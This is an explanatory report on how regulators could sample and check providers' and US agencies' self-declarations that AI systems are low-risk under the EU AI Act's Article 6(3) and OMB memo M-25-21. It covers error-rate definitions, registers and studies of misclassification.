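# Designing sampling regimes to catch AI systems wrongly declared low-risk

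## How AI systems come to be declared low-risk by their own providers

Laws tend to sort AI systems by the harm they could do, and to put heavy duties only on the group that could do the most. In the European Union, a system's "provider" (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) does much of this sorting. In the US federal government, the agency that uses the system does it. A low-risk declaration is a provider's or user's recorded decision that its system falls outside the regulated high-risk class. Once it is made, most of the duties no longer apply.

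Usually, nobody examines a provider's low-risk declaration before it takes effect. A public authority can check it later, and will sometimes find a misclassified system, meaning one that the provider declared low-risk although the rules, correctly applied, make it high-risk. Checks take skilled staff, so an authority will check some declarations and have to draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a register holds 3,000 low-risk declarations. How many must the authority check, and which ones, before it can state that at most 5% of them are wrong? Auditors and tax offices have worked on similar questions for decades, but their methods only work here if the law gives the authority a list of declarations to sample from and the right to examine any that are selected.

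### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need a third-party safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Only systems on the Annex III list can use the exemption that lets providers declare their own systems low-risk.

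A system on the list is high-risk by default, but Article 6(3) exempts some. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm text, reproduces the article as it now stands. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow recital 53 of the Act.

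- The system does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or swaying the earlier human judgment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that flags a teacher's out-of-pattern grades after the fact would fit.
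- It prepares the ground for an assessment on the list, for instance by translating documents before an official reads them.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, finances, health, behaviour or the like. A recruitment tool that scores applicants therefore cannot qualify for the exemption, though one that only converts CVs into a uniform format can.

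Article 6(3) is unclear about how its "no significant risk" test and its four conditions fit together. Under the article, the test applies where any of the conditions holds, so a provider could argue that meeting one is enough. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reads the article as requiring both no significant risk and one of the conditions, a stricter reading under which more low-risk declarations are wrong.

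Classification also depends on what the system is for, which the provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat classification as the provider's own assessment, supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. They also limit how far a provider can avoid a high-risk classification through wording. If the sales material presents a system as good for almost anything, its purpose includes the high-risk uses, and forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not change this when the examples and marketing promote them. According to Paul Weiss, the draft applies the same logic to AI agents, so if the combined system does not qualify for the exemption, splitting it into harmless parts does not make it exempt.

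These guidelines are not final. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, records that the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, took comments until 23 June and set no formal timetable for adoption. By early December the Commission had not announced a final version. Even a final version will not bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Article 80 directs authorities to the guidelines when they evaluate a classification, so a change in the examples can make a correct declaration wrong. An authority that wants to measure an error rate should choose which version its staff will apply throughout before the first check.

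A provider can also avoid the high-risk class by concluding that its system is not on the Annex III list at all. It then registers nothing and need not record its reasoning. If the provider is wrong, sampling from a register of low-risk declarations cannot catch the mistake, because no declaration exists.

### What a declaration costs and what it saves

A provider that claims the exemption must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give that documentation to a national authority on request (Article 6(4)). It must also register itself and the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)).

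In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration duty for exempt systems. Authorities would still have had the right to demand assessments, but they would have lost the list of providers to ask. Paul Weiss reports that the legislators kept the duty after the EU's two data protection bodies objected. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states in its recitals that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance", but it shortens the entry a provider must file.

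The saving from declaring a system low-risk is much larger. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. It must also govern its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment, and report serious incidents. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates were made for an earlier draft of the law, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

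Apart from their own costs, providers have a commercial reason to declare a system low-risk, because they can then offer buyers a product with less paperwork. Organisations that use a high-risk system ("deployers") have duties of their own, and some must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which that assessment becomes compulsory.

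A provider has to weigh the saving against the risk of fines. Under Article 80(7), if an authority establishes that a provider misclassified a system to escape the high-risk requirements, the provider is liable to fines under Article 99. Fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extends that relief to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps". Supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to an authority's request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

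Article 80 treats an honest misclassification more leniently than a deliberate one. The authority orders the provider to make the system comply by a deadline, and the article provides for a fine if the provider misses it. An unsure provider therefore has some reason to declare its system low-risk and wait, provided its documentation looks like a good-faith assessment.

Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million tier of fines, does not list Article 49(2), so for most exempt systems the penalty for failing to register depends on national law. The European Parliament and Council allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain systems directly, to fine breaches of any applicable provision of the Act at that tier, including those Article 99(4) does not list.

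### Whether an authority may check at random

An authority may choose exempt systems to check by lottery, as long as the check begins with the documents. Read alone, Article 80(1) would rule this out, because it provides for an authority to evaluate an exempt system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system is in fact high-risk. But Article 80(8) separately allows "appropriate checks", drawing in particular on the EU database, without requiring such a reason. Article 6(4) also requires providers to hand over their assessment on request, even if the authority has no suspicion.

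An authority can select declarations at random and ask for the assessment behind each, but it cannot open a formal evaluation of a system just because its declaration was selected. It can do so if the assessment looks inadequate or the provider's website contradicts it.

A sampling design that gives every declaration some chance of selection, and riskier ones a higher chance, is legally safer than one that gives them all the same chance. Article 80(8) refers to the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Article 11 of that law requires authorities to follow a risk-based approach, weighing factors such as possible hazards, an operator's past record and complaints. An equal-chance draw appears to conflict with that approach, but Article 11 also provides for checks on adequate samples and does not forbid selecting some declarations at random.

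The rules are similar for systems under the AI Office. The Office's remit covers, with exceptions, systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council require reasonable grounds for suspicion before the Office starts an investigation, but let it use its powers on its own initiative before that point. The Office can ask for information through a "simple request", which a provider may ignore, or through a formal decision, which is binding and can be backed with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The choice matters a good deal for a random sample, because the providers who decline a simple request are unlikely to be a random selection of those who received one.

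On-site inspections are hard to combine with random selection. Where national law requires a judge to authorise entry, the judge may ask what grounds the AI Office has for suspecting an infringement, and selecting a system at random provides none. In practice, random checks will mostly be document checks, at least at first.

### When registration starts

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The postponement does not affect Article 49, which is in Section 5 of the same chapter and has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 80, the enforcement article, began to apply on the same day. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the penalties chapter began to apply a year earlier, on 2 August 2025.

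The registration duty has almost no practical effect yet. It applies to providers who have concluded that a system is not high-risk under Article 6(3). Article 6 is in Section 1, and neither the default in Article 6(2) nor the exemption from it applies to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The duty therefore seems to have been formally in force since August 2026, but providers will only have to act on it from that later date.

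The postponement probably also covers the exemption and its paperwork. It could be read literally to leave them out, since it applies to systems "classified as high-risk" and an exempt system is by definition not classified that way. But that reading would require providers of harmless systems to register sixteen months before providers of dangerous ones had to do anything, which the legislators can hardly have meant.

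High-risk systems already on the market before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An authority that opens the register in early 2028 should therefore expect to find mostly new systems.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The American counterpart covers AI that the government itself uses. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil liberties, on access to housing, credit, employment or government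 services, and on health and critical infrastructure.

The memo also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact, such as patient diagnosis and decisions on federal benefits. An agency can overturn this presumption itself by finding that a listed use does not meet the definition, for instance because an official decides on other evidence and the AI output is only a minor input. Once recorded, this finding is a low-risk declaration by a user. The public inventory of agencies' AI uses has a category for such cases.

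The agency that makes the finding does not have to follow the memo's minimum practices for high-impact AI, which are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route of appeal for people affected, and consultation with users and the public. Agencies had a year from the memo's issue to adopt these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet them unless they obtain a waiver.

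The memo does not require an outside body to agree with an agency's finding first, and it has no equivalent of Article 80, which provides for a separate authority and fines. A system can escape the stricter category under Article 6(3) by "not materially influencing the outcome" of a decision, and under the memo by not being the decision's principal basis. The regimes share a weakness because both tests depend on how much people actually rely on the system, and the party that benefits from a low estimate writes the first account of that reliance.

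### Population, sample and upper confidence bound

The *population* is the set of declarations an authority wants to describe, here all 3,000 on the register. The *sample* is the set it checks. The authority wants to know the *false omission rate*, the share of low-risk declarations that are wrong. People often confuse this with the *false negative rate*, the share of all truly high-risk systems that were declared low-risk. To calculate the false negative rate, the authority would also need to count the high-risk systems that providers classified correctly, which are not on a register of low-risk declarations.

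In *random selection*, the authority draws the sample by chance and knows each declaration's probability of being picked, called its *inclusion probability*. If staff instead check the ten declarations that drew complaints and find six wrong, they cannot infer that 60% of the rest are wrong.

If an authority checks ten declarations drawn at random from a register of 20 and finds no errors, its best single guess at the false omission rate is zero, but the ten unchecked declarations may still contain errors. If exactly one of the 20 declarations were wrong, the chance of missing it would be 10/20, or 50%. If two were wrong, the chance of missing both would be 10/20 × 9/19, about 24%. Each further error makes a clean sample less likely, so a clean random sample supports an upper limit on the false omission rate.

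| Wrong declarations among the 20 | Chance that ten random checks find none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 4% |

The authority now decides how much risk of a misleadingly clean sample it will accept, usually 5%. If four declarations were wrong, a clean sample would occur only about 4% of the time, so the authority rules out four or more. If three were wrong, the chance would be 11%, so it cannot rule out three. Its *upper confidence bound* is therefore 3 out of 20, or 15%.

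The 5% means that, over many repeated draws, a bound computed this way falls below the true rate in at most 5% of samples. It does not mean that this particular register has a 95% chance of being under 15%. The calculation also assumes that checking a misclassified system always reveals the error. Even on that generous assumption, about one declaration in seven could still be wrong after the authority has examined half the register and found no errors.

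## What counts as a misclassification, and how common it is

An authority that says "at most 5% of declarations are wrong" has already decided what counts as wrong and what the 5% is a share of. Readers may not notice either decision, but changing the denominator alone can turn an error rate of 2% into 17%.

### Four ways to state the error

Suppose a register holds 3,000 low-risk declarations, and 60 of them are wrong. Providers have correctly classified another 300 systems as high-risk. The example leaves out cautious providers who treat a harmless system as high-risk, since that mistake costs them money but leaves nobody unprotected.

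| | Truly high-risk | Truly not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared low-risk | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |
| Classified as high-risk | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 360 | 2,940 | 3,300 |

The false omission rate is therefore 60/3,000, or 2%, and the false negative rate is 60/360, or about 17%.

A hospital or ministry deciding how far to trust a supplier's low-risk declaration needs the false omission rate, while a legislator checking whether the law is being applied to the systems it was written for needs the false negative rate. One rate can change without the other. If providers registered another 3,000 harmless systems, the false omission rate would halve to 1%, but one in six high-risk systems would still escape the rules.

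The difference matters for how much checking an authority has to do. If it shows that at most 5% of the 3,000 declarations are wrong, 150 systems could still be misclassified, which would be a third of all 450 high-risk systems. To guarantee that no more than a tenth of high-risk systems are misclassified, it would have to rule out more than 33 errors, an upper limit of about 1.1% on the false omission rate. That guarantee would cover only registered systems, and it would hold only if the 300 high-risk classifications are right.

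Machine learning researchers usually report "recall", which is one minus the false negative rate. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), for example, reports a recall of 0.88 for an automated classifier on invented high-risk scenarios, meaning it missed 12% of them. To calculate the false omission rate, one would also need to know how many scenarios the classifier put in the lower classes.

The number of misclassified systems, here 60, is the figure to use for planning staff, because each one is a case that somebody has to open, argue and close. If the register doubles and the false omission rate stays at 2%, the authority will have 120 cases.

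Unlike these three figures, a harm-weighted rate counts a tool that handles half a million job applications more heavily than one that ten people encounter. The authority gives every declaration a weight, such as the number of people the system affects in a year, and divides the total weight of the wrong declarations by the total weight of all 3,000. Suppose one of the 60 misclassified systems is a CV-screening tool on a large job site that affects 500,000 people, and every other system affects 1,000. The wrong declarations then have a total weight of 559,000 out of 3,499,000, so the harm-weighted rate is 16%. Without that tool it would be about 2%. A rate that depends so heavily on one system is hard to estimate from a random sample, which will usually miss that system. People can also disagree about the weights, because a wrongly refused benefit and a wrongly sorted letter do not do the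 same harm, and a registration entry does not normally give the number of people affected.

### When experts disagree

All four figures assume that someone can tell whether each declaration is right, which is easier for some systems than for others. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics researchers to classify two open-source systems from their documentation. All five classified a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three researchers considered it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibits it, and one could not tell.

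Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues chose the scan tool partly because it was contestable, so the split does not show how often experts disagree. The five were also ethics researchers, and a panel of lawyers might have divided differently. But any large register will contain contestable systems, and an authority has to decide beforehand how to count them. It can set written rules for how many reviewers examine a declaration and who settles a tie, and it can publish the contested cases separately. If reviewers agreed that 60 of the 3,000 declarations were wrong and could not agree on another 45, the false omission rate would be 2% without the contested cases and 3.5% with them. An authority that wants to state an upper limit should use the higher figure.

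A misclassified system is one that belongs in the high-risk class, so the count would leave out a prohibited system declared low-risk, even though that is the worst case. The scan tool would be left out for this reason if the reviewer who thought it was prohibited is right. The authority should report any prohibited systems it finds on a separate line.

### When the use, the system or the number of users changes

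A deployer may use a system for something its provider never intended. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues note that Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines the intended purpose by the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation the provider supplies. If an employer takes a tool sold for filing documents and uses it to rank applicants, the provider's declaration is still right. Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Applicants don't benefit from this if the employer ignores those duties, so an authority has good reason to count such cases, but they do not belong in the false omission rate. However, if the provider's own advertising shows customers ranking applicants with the tool, the declaration is wrong.

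US agencies declare their own uses, so this gap rarely arises. If officials rely on an AI score more heavily than the agency assumed in its recorded finding, the finding is wrong.

A correct declaration can also become wrong when the system changes. A provider might register a tool in March that only puts CVs into a uniform format, then add a ranking feature in September. An authority that wants a misclassification rate for the whole register should judge every sampled declaration as of the same date. It should separately note when each error began, because that bears on whether the provider deserves a fine.

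Registers also change over time. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), encourages agencies to keep updating their public lists of AI uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies updated their lists in April 2026, around the deadline for high-impact uses to meet the minimum practices, and in some cases removed the high-impact label. Two researchers who downloaded the lists a month apart could therefore get different counts of high-impact uses. An authority should save a dated copy of its register before it draws a sample.

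One product can also have many deployments. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a report from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, describes shift-planning software that may be low-risk when it works from expected customer numbers and high-risk when it works from the characteristics of employees. Suppose a provider declares one program with both settings low-risk and sells it to 200 firms, ten of which use the employee setting. That is one misclassification if the authority counts declarations, because the purposes the provider offers include a high-risk one, and ten out of 200 if it counts deployments. Counting declarations suits a false omission rate, since the authority samples declarations. The authority can include the number of deployments in the weight when it calculates a harm-weighted rate.

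American agencies instead count use cases, which OMB defines as specific scenarios in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so one product can produce several entries. But for some everyday uses, such as sorting email or drafting text, the guidance lets an agency report one entry for many offices. Because the two regimes count differently, their error rates would not be comparable even if both existed.

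### Honest error, doubtful reading and deliberate misreporting

A provider can get a classification wrong in at least three ways. It may misunderstand a term or overlook a rule. It may choose a reading of an unclear rule that a court would reject. Or it may know that the system is high-risk and declare that it is not.

All three kinds of error belong in the false omission rate, because the people affected lose the same protections whatever the provider's intent. The remedies differ. Clearer examples help with misunderstandings. One authoritative decision can correct a doubtful reading wherever it occurs. Such errors may come in batches, since if forty providers copy a consultant's faulty template, forty declarations are wrong for the same reason. Deliberate misreporting calls for penalties. It is also the kind most likely to survive a check, because a provider that knows its system is high-risk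 can write the documentation to make it look harmless. Deliberate cases will therefore probably make up a smaller share of the errors an authority finds than of all errors.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain why it is hard to distinguish doubtful misclassifications from deliberate ones. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but neither the legislator nor the Commission has prescribed a method for calculating it. Providers have an incentive to get their systems into a lower risk class, and if they may choose the method, they can choose one that produces that result. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". For example, if a screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, its provider can describe the risk as 0.1% per applicant or, if 100,000 people apply each year,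 as 100 wrong rejections a year. Both figures are true, but the first looks much less significant.

A US case shows how little an outsider can tell from a declaration. In 2024, the health department's office for refugee children listed an AI tool for triaging reports about the safety of children who had left its care. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should read first, and the department put it in the category for risky uses. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes a very similar entry, under another name, in the department's 2025 inventory. The new entry lists extracting data and checking forms for completeness but no longer mentions priorities, and the department declares the use not high-impact. The declaration may well be right if the office dropped the recommendations, but if it only removed them from the description, the declaration is probably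 wrong, and somebody may have known it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that the department's justifications run to two sentences and could reflect a "faithful" or an "opportunistic" reading of the rule.

An authority that records the cause of each error should therefore let its staff answer "unclear" and expect them to do so often.

### What happens when practitioners classify their own systems

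In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) turned the Act's rules into a web tool that asks the user a series of questions to determine a risk class. Seventy-eight employees of one large international company tried it. Eleven used it on a real AI project of their own while at least two members of the research team watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the tool logged which help texts they opened.

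Twenty-one of the 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine said they had trouble with the question of whether other EU product law applied to their system and required a third-party assessment. That question concerns AI in products such as machines and medical devices, which cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, so the most common complaint has little to do with the declarations on an EU register. Ten of the eleven observed users answered a follow-up questionnaire, and half of those who answered the item on confidence agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

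Some users reached the wrong class. Schnitzer and colleagues mention several cases in which a practitioner misread a term, and they warn that unsure users may continue with a doubtful answer. "Safety component" caused particular trouble because the AI Act and other EU laws define it differently. Other mistakes push a system into a stricter class than is correct. When asked about prohibited practices, for example, several users considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended purpose.

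The study did not count misclassifications, so it gives no error rate. Its published results do not compare the 67 users' answers with an expert's classification of the same systems. The number of users who reported difficulty, 21, does not measure misclassification, since people can struggle with a question and get it right, or misread a term without noticing. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that focused on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act.

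The web tool itself relies on a doubtful reading of Article 6(3). It has questions on whether one or more of the article's conditions apply and whether the system profiles people, but no separate question on whether the system poses a significant risk of harm. On the stricter interpretation, a provider must both satisfy a condition and show that there is no significant risk, so an employee could answer every question truthfully and still get a wrong low-risk result. Two legal experts had approved the questions. If many companies adopt tools like this one, one debatable design choice could cause a large share of the errors on a register.

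### Estimates of how many systems are high-risk

Several other studies examine what share of AI systems is high-risk. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put it at 5% to 15%.

In March 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* tested that estimate on 106 systems from a public library of examples in areas such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. appliedAI's staff classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Much of the doubt came from undefined terms, which left it unclear, for example, what counts as critical infrastructure or when software "allocates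 tasks" to workers.

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a larger German list, using the Commission's original 2021 draft of the Act. Experts in computer science and law reviewed AI products and projects listed by the Plattform Lernende Systeme and concluded that the Act would regulate about 30% of them. They cautioned that the list was not representative. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes the platform as a place for exchanging examples of AI research and applications, so the list favours projects that people wanted to show.

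Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they were based on drafts with no exemption like the one in Article 6(3). The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges this for the 106 systems in its notes.

A newer study, by appliedAI Institute, uses the law as adopted. The Institute collected 2,451 products and uses from the websites of 628 German AI startups, had five language models vote on the risk class of each, and had human reviewers check the results. It could not classify 69 of the startups. It found 142 of the other 559 (25%) to be high-risk and concluded that the Commission's estimate had been too low for this group. The data don't support that conclusion, because the Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the Institute counted a startup as high-risk if any one of its products was. The startups had almost four products each on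 average, so if every high-risk startup had only one high-risk product, the share of products would be about 6%. The Institute also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, because it lacked official guidance, so some of the 142 might correctly declare their systems low-risk.

In the same study, the reviewers found no high-risk startups among the 220 that the models had classed as low-risk, an apparent false omission rate of zero. But the reviewers started from the models' label and recorded it as final when both accepted it, so they may have missed some errors. They did correct the models in the other direction, moving 49 startups from high-risk to low-risk.

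Such estimates vary too widely for an authority to work out a useful number of errors by subtracting the systems its register already lists as high-risk. In the example there are 3,300 systems, and providers have classified 300 as high-risk. If 15% of the 3,300 were truly high-risk, there would be 495 high-risk systems, so providers must have wrongly declared 195 of them low-risk. At 5% there would be only 165 high-risk systems, fewer than providers have already reported. At 18% to 58% there would be between 294 and 1,614 errors. The estimates also describe AI systems in general, while the EU database will hold only systems from the Annex III areas, both those that providers classify as high-risk and those they declare exempt.

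It is unclear which class providers choose when in doubt. In 2023 appliedAI assumed that companies would choose the high-risk class to be safe, and reported that vendors already saw customers avoiding anything that might fall into it. Gasiola and colleagues instead expect pressure on providers to avoid the high-risk class. Nobody has the data to settle this for Europe, because Annex III providers do not have to act on the classification rules until December 2027.

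### The 2025 US inventory

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the 2025 US federal inventory, or 12.3%. FedScoop reports another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then declared not to be. These declarations are the nearest American equivalent to those under Article 6(3).

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file, confirms the figure of 110. It lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact and 110 are labeled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". It warns that searching the file for "high-impact" returns both groups and so overcounts high-impact uses by 110. The sources disagree on the number of reporting agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56,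 while Brookings and AI Analytics give 41.

If all 110 declarations were wrong and every other entry were right, there would be 555 truly high-impact uses, and agencies would have missed 20% of them. If all 110 were also right, the false negative rate would be zero. The inventory contains only what each agency says about itself, so it can't be used to narrow this range. The rate could also be higher than 20%, because the remaining 3,056 entries may contain errors too. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies justified their declarations by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said in the same article that this can be very hard to determine when a person decides with the help of an AI output. She thought it would be much easier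 to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

Brookings also compared the inventory with the previous year's, when the Biden administration's categories were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". It could match more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those that had carried one of the old labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies again cited the principal basis test for more than half of these downgrades. Eight uses moved up to high-impact.

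The 32 downgrades make up 15% of the matched uses with an old label, but that is not an error rate. An agency could downgrade a use correctly because the old test, which Brookings describes as covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, is broader than the new test of being the principal basis for it. FedScoop considers the two administrations' definitions relatively similar, which would make the downgrades harder to explain. The matching also drops uses whose names changed, so the tool for triaging reports about refugee children would be easy to miss.

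The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stands out most because it reported 447 uses, more than any other agency, and only two of them are high-impact. Another 13 are among the 110. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which also does a lot of medical work, 59% of uses are high-impact. HHS did not answer detailed questions from FedScoop, which says the published information does not show whether the department is misclassifying anything. A low share can have an innocent explanation. NASA has one high-impact use among 425 and says that most of its AI is still in research. It listed 18 uses a year earlier and attributes the increase to changes in reporting. Without NASA, the high-impact share across the government would be 13.9% instead of 12.3%.

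An inspector can use comparisons like these to decide where to look first. To get an error rate, someone independent of the agencies would have to re-examine a random sample of the declarations, or all of them, which is feasible for the 110. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), reminds agencies that an official who finds that a presumed high-impact use does not fit the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Each case should therefore have a document to check.

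The result would apply only to those 110 files. In 2024 the health department put a planned tool for nursing scholarships in the category for risky uses. The tool would read applicants' essays and make "the first cut at scoring", according to the inventory. In 2025 the department listed it as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact, so a reviewer who read all 110 files would not see it.

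## The list from which systems are drawn

Statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the *sampling frame*. A system that is not on the list has an inclusion probability of zero. Checking more of the listed systems will not reveal anything about the missing ones, because the results would be the same whether the missing systems were all harmless or all high-risk.

Suppose the register holds 3,000 low-risk declarations, 60 of them wrong, and a separate list holds 300 systems that providers correctly classified as high-risk. Another 140 high-risk systems appear on neither list. An authority that checked all 3,000 declarations perfectly would find the 60 errors and correctly report a false omission rate of 2%. But 200 of the 500 high-risk systems, or 40%, would be escaping the rules. An estimate based only on the two lists would be 60 of 360, or one in six.

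### Exempt systems and systems on no list

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and both wrongly treat it as low-risk. The first claims the Article 6(3) exemption, arguing that its tool only prepares a human decision, and registers the tool. The second describes its product as general document software, concludes that Annex III does not cover it, and registers nothing. A sample drawn from the register therefore cannot catch the second company's product.

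Arguing that Annex III does not apply also involves less paperwork than claiming the exemption, so a provider with a weak case for the exemption may prefer to do that. More frequent checks of the register would strengthen that preference. The false omission rate could then fall simply because bad declarations were no longer in the register.

Some systems will be missing from the list, perhaps because the provider believes its software is not AI or has never heard of the duty to register. The authority can also create a gap by drawing from only part of the database. For example, a sample from the public section alone would miss entries for law enforcement, migration and border control, which Article 49(4) places in a non-public section.

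### What the EU register will hold

In the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, Section B covers exempt systems and has seven items: the provider's contact details, those of anyone filing on its behalf, those of its authorised representative, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the condition or conditions of Article 6(3) the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market.

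The European Parliament and Council deleted points 7 and 9 in the 2026 amendment. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an earlier version of the list, has the wording of both. Point 7 was a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 was the Member States where the system is available.

The loss of point 7 doesn't affect a purely random draw, but it hampers an authority that wants to check riskier declarations more often, because the authority now has little more than the stated purpose and the claimed condition to judge risk by. Staff could have used the summaries to find grounds that contradicted the purpose, or to notice forty near-identical texts copied from one consultant's template. Now they have to request the full assessments to do this. Neither version of Section B has a field for the Annex III area, so anyone who wants separate results for recruitment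 and credit has to read the entries to sort them.

Without point 9, even random selection is harder for a national authority. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 exempt systems are on sale in one country, and its authority wants to check 100 of them. It can no longer filter the register by country, and a provider's address does not show where it sells. The authority would have to draw about 500 entries and ask each provider whether the system is available in the country. If every provider answered truthfully, the 100 or so available systems would be a random sample of the exempt systems on the national market. The national authorities could instead draw one sample for the whole EU and divide the work, but this would give them a single European rate rather than a rate for each country.

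The Commission proposed that the European Parliament and Council end this registration altogether, presenting the change as a lighter burden for providers whose systems do only narrow or procedural tasks. It estimated that the whole package, including this change, would save €297 million to €433 million. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm note, calls registration a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. The recital on the shorter entry relies on similar reasoning. These arguments largely depend on the declarations being correct, which an authority would use the register to check.

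*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, opposed ending registration because authorities would not necessarily have known whom to ask for documents. That seems clearly right. The paper also objects that the shorter entry makes systems harder to track across countries and self-exemptions harder to scrutinise. This second objection applies more to outsiders than to authorities, which can still obtain a provider's grounds by asking for the assessment. Journalists and campaign groups have no such right, and they are among those most likely to notice an unlisted system.

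### When organisations decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little outsiders can learn when there is no list of systems. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results online and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices, and found reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

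The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one be covered. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done the audit and kept it private, or posted it where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term *null compliance* when an investigator cannot tell a breach from a case outside the law. On their figures, the share of the 391 employers in breach of the audit duty could be anything from zero to 95%.

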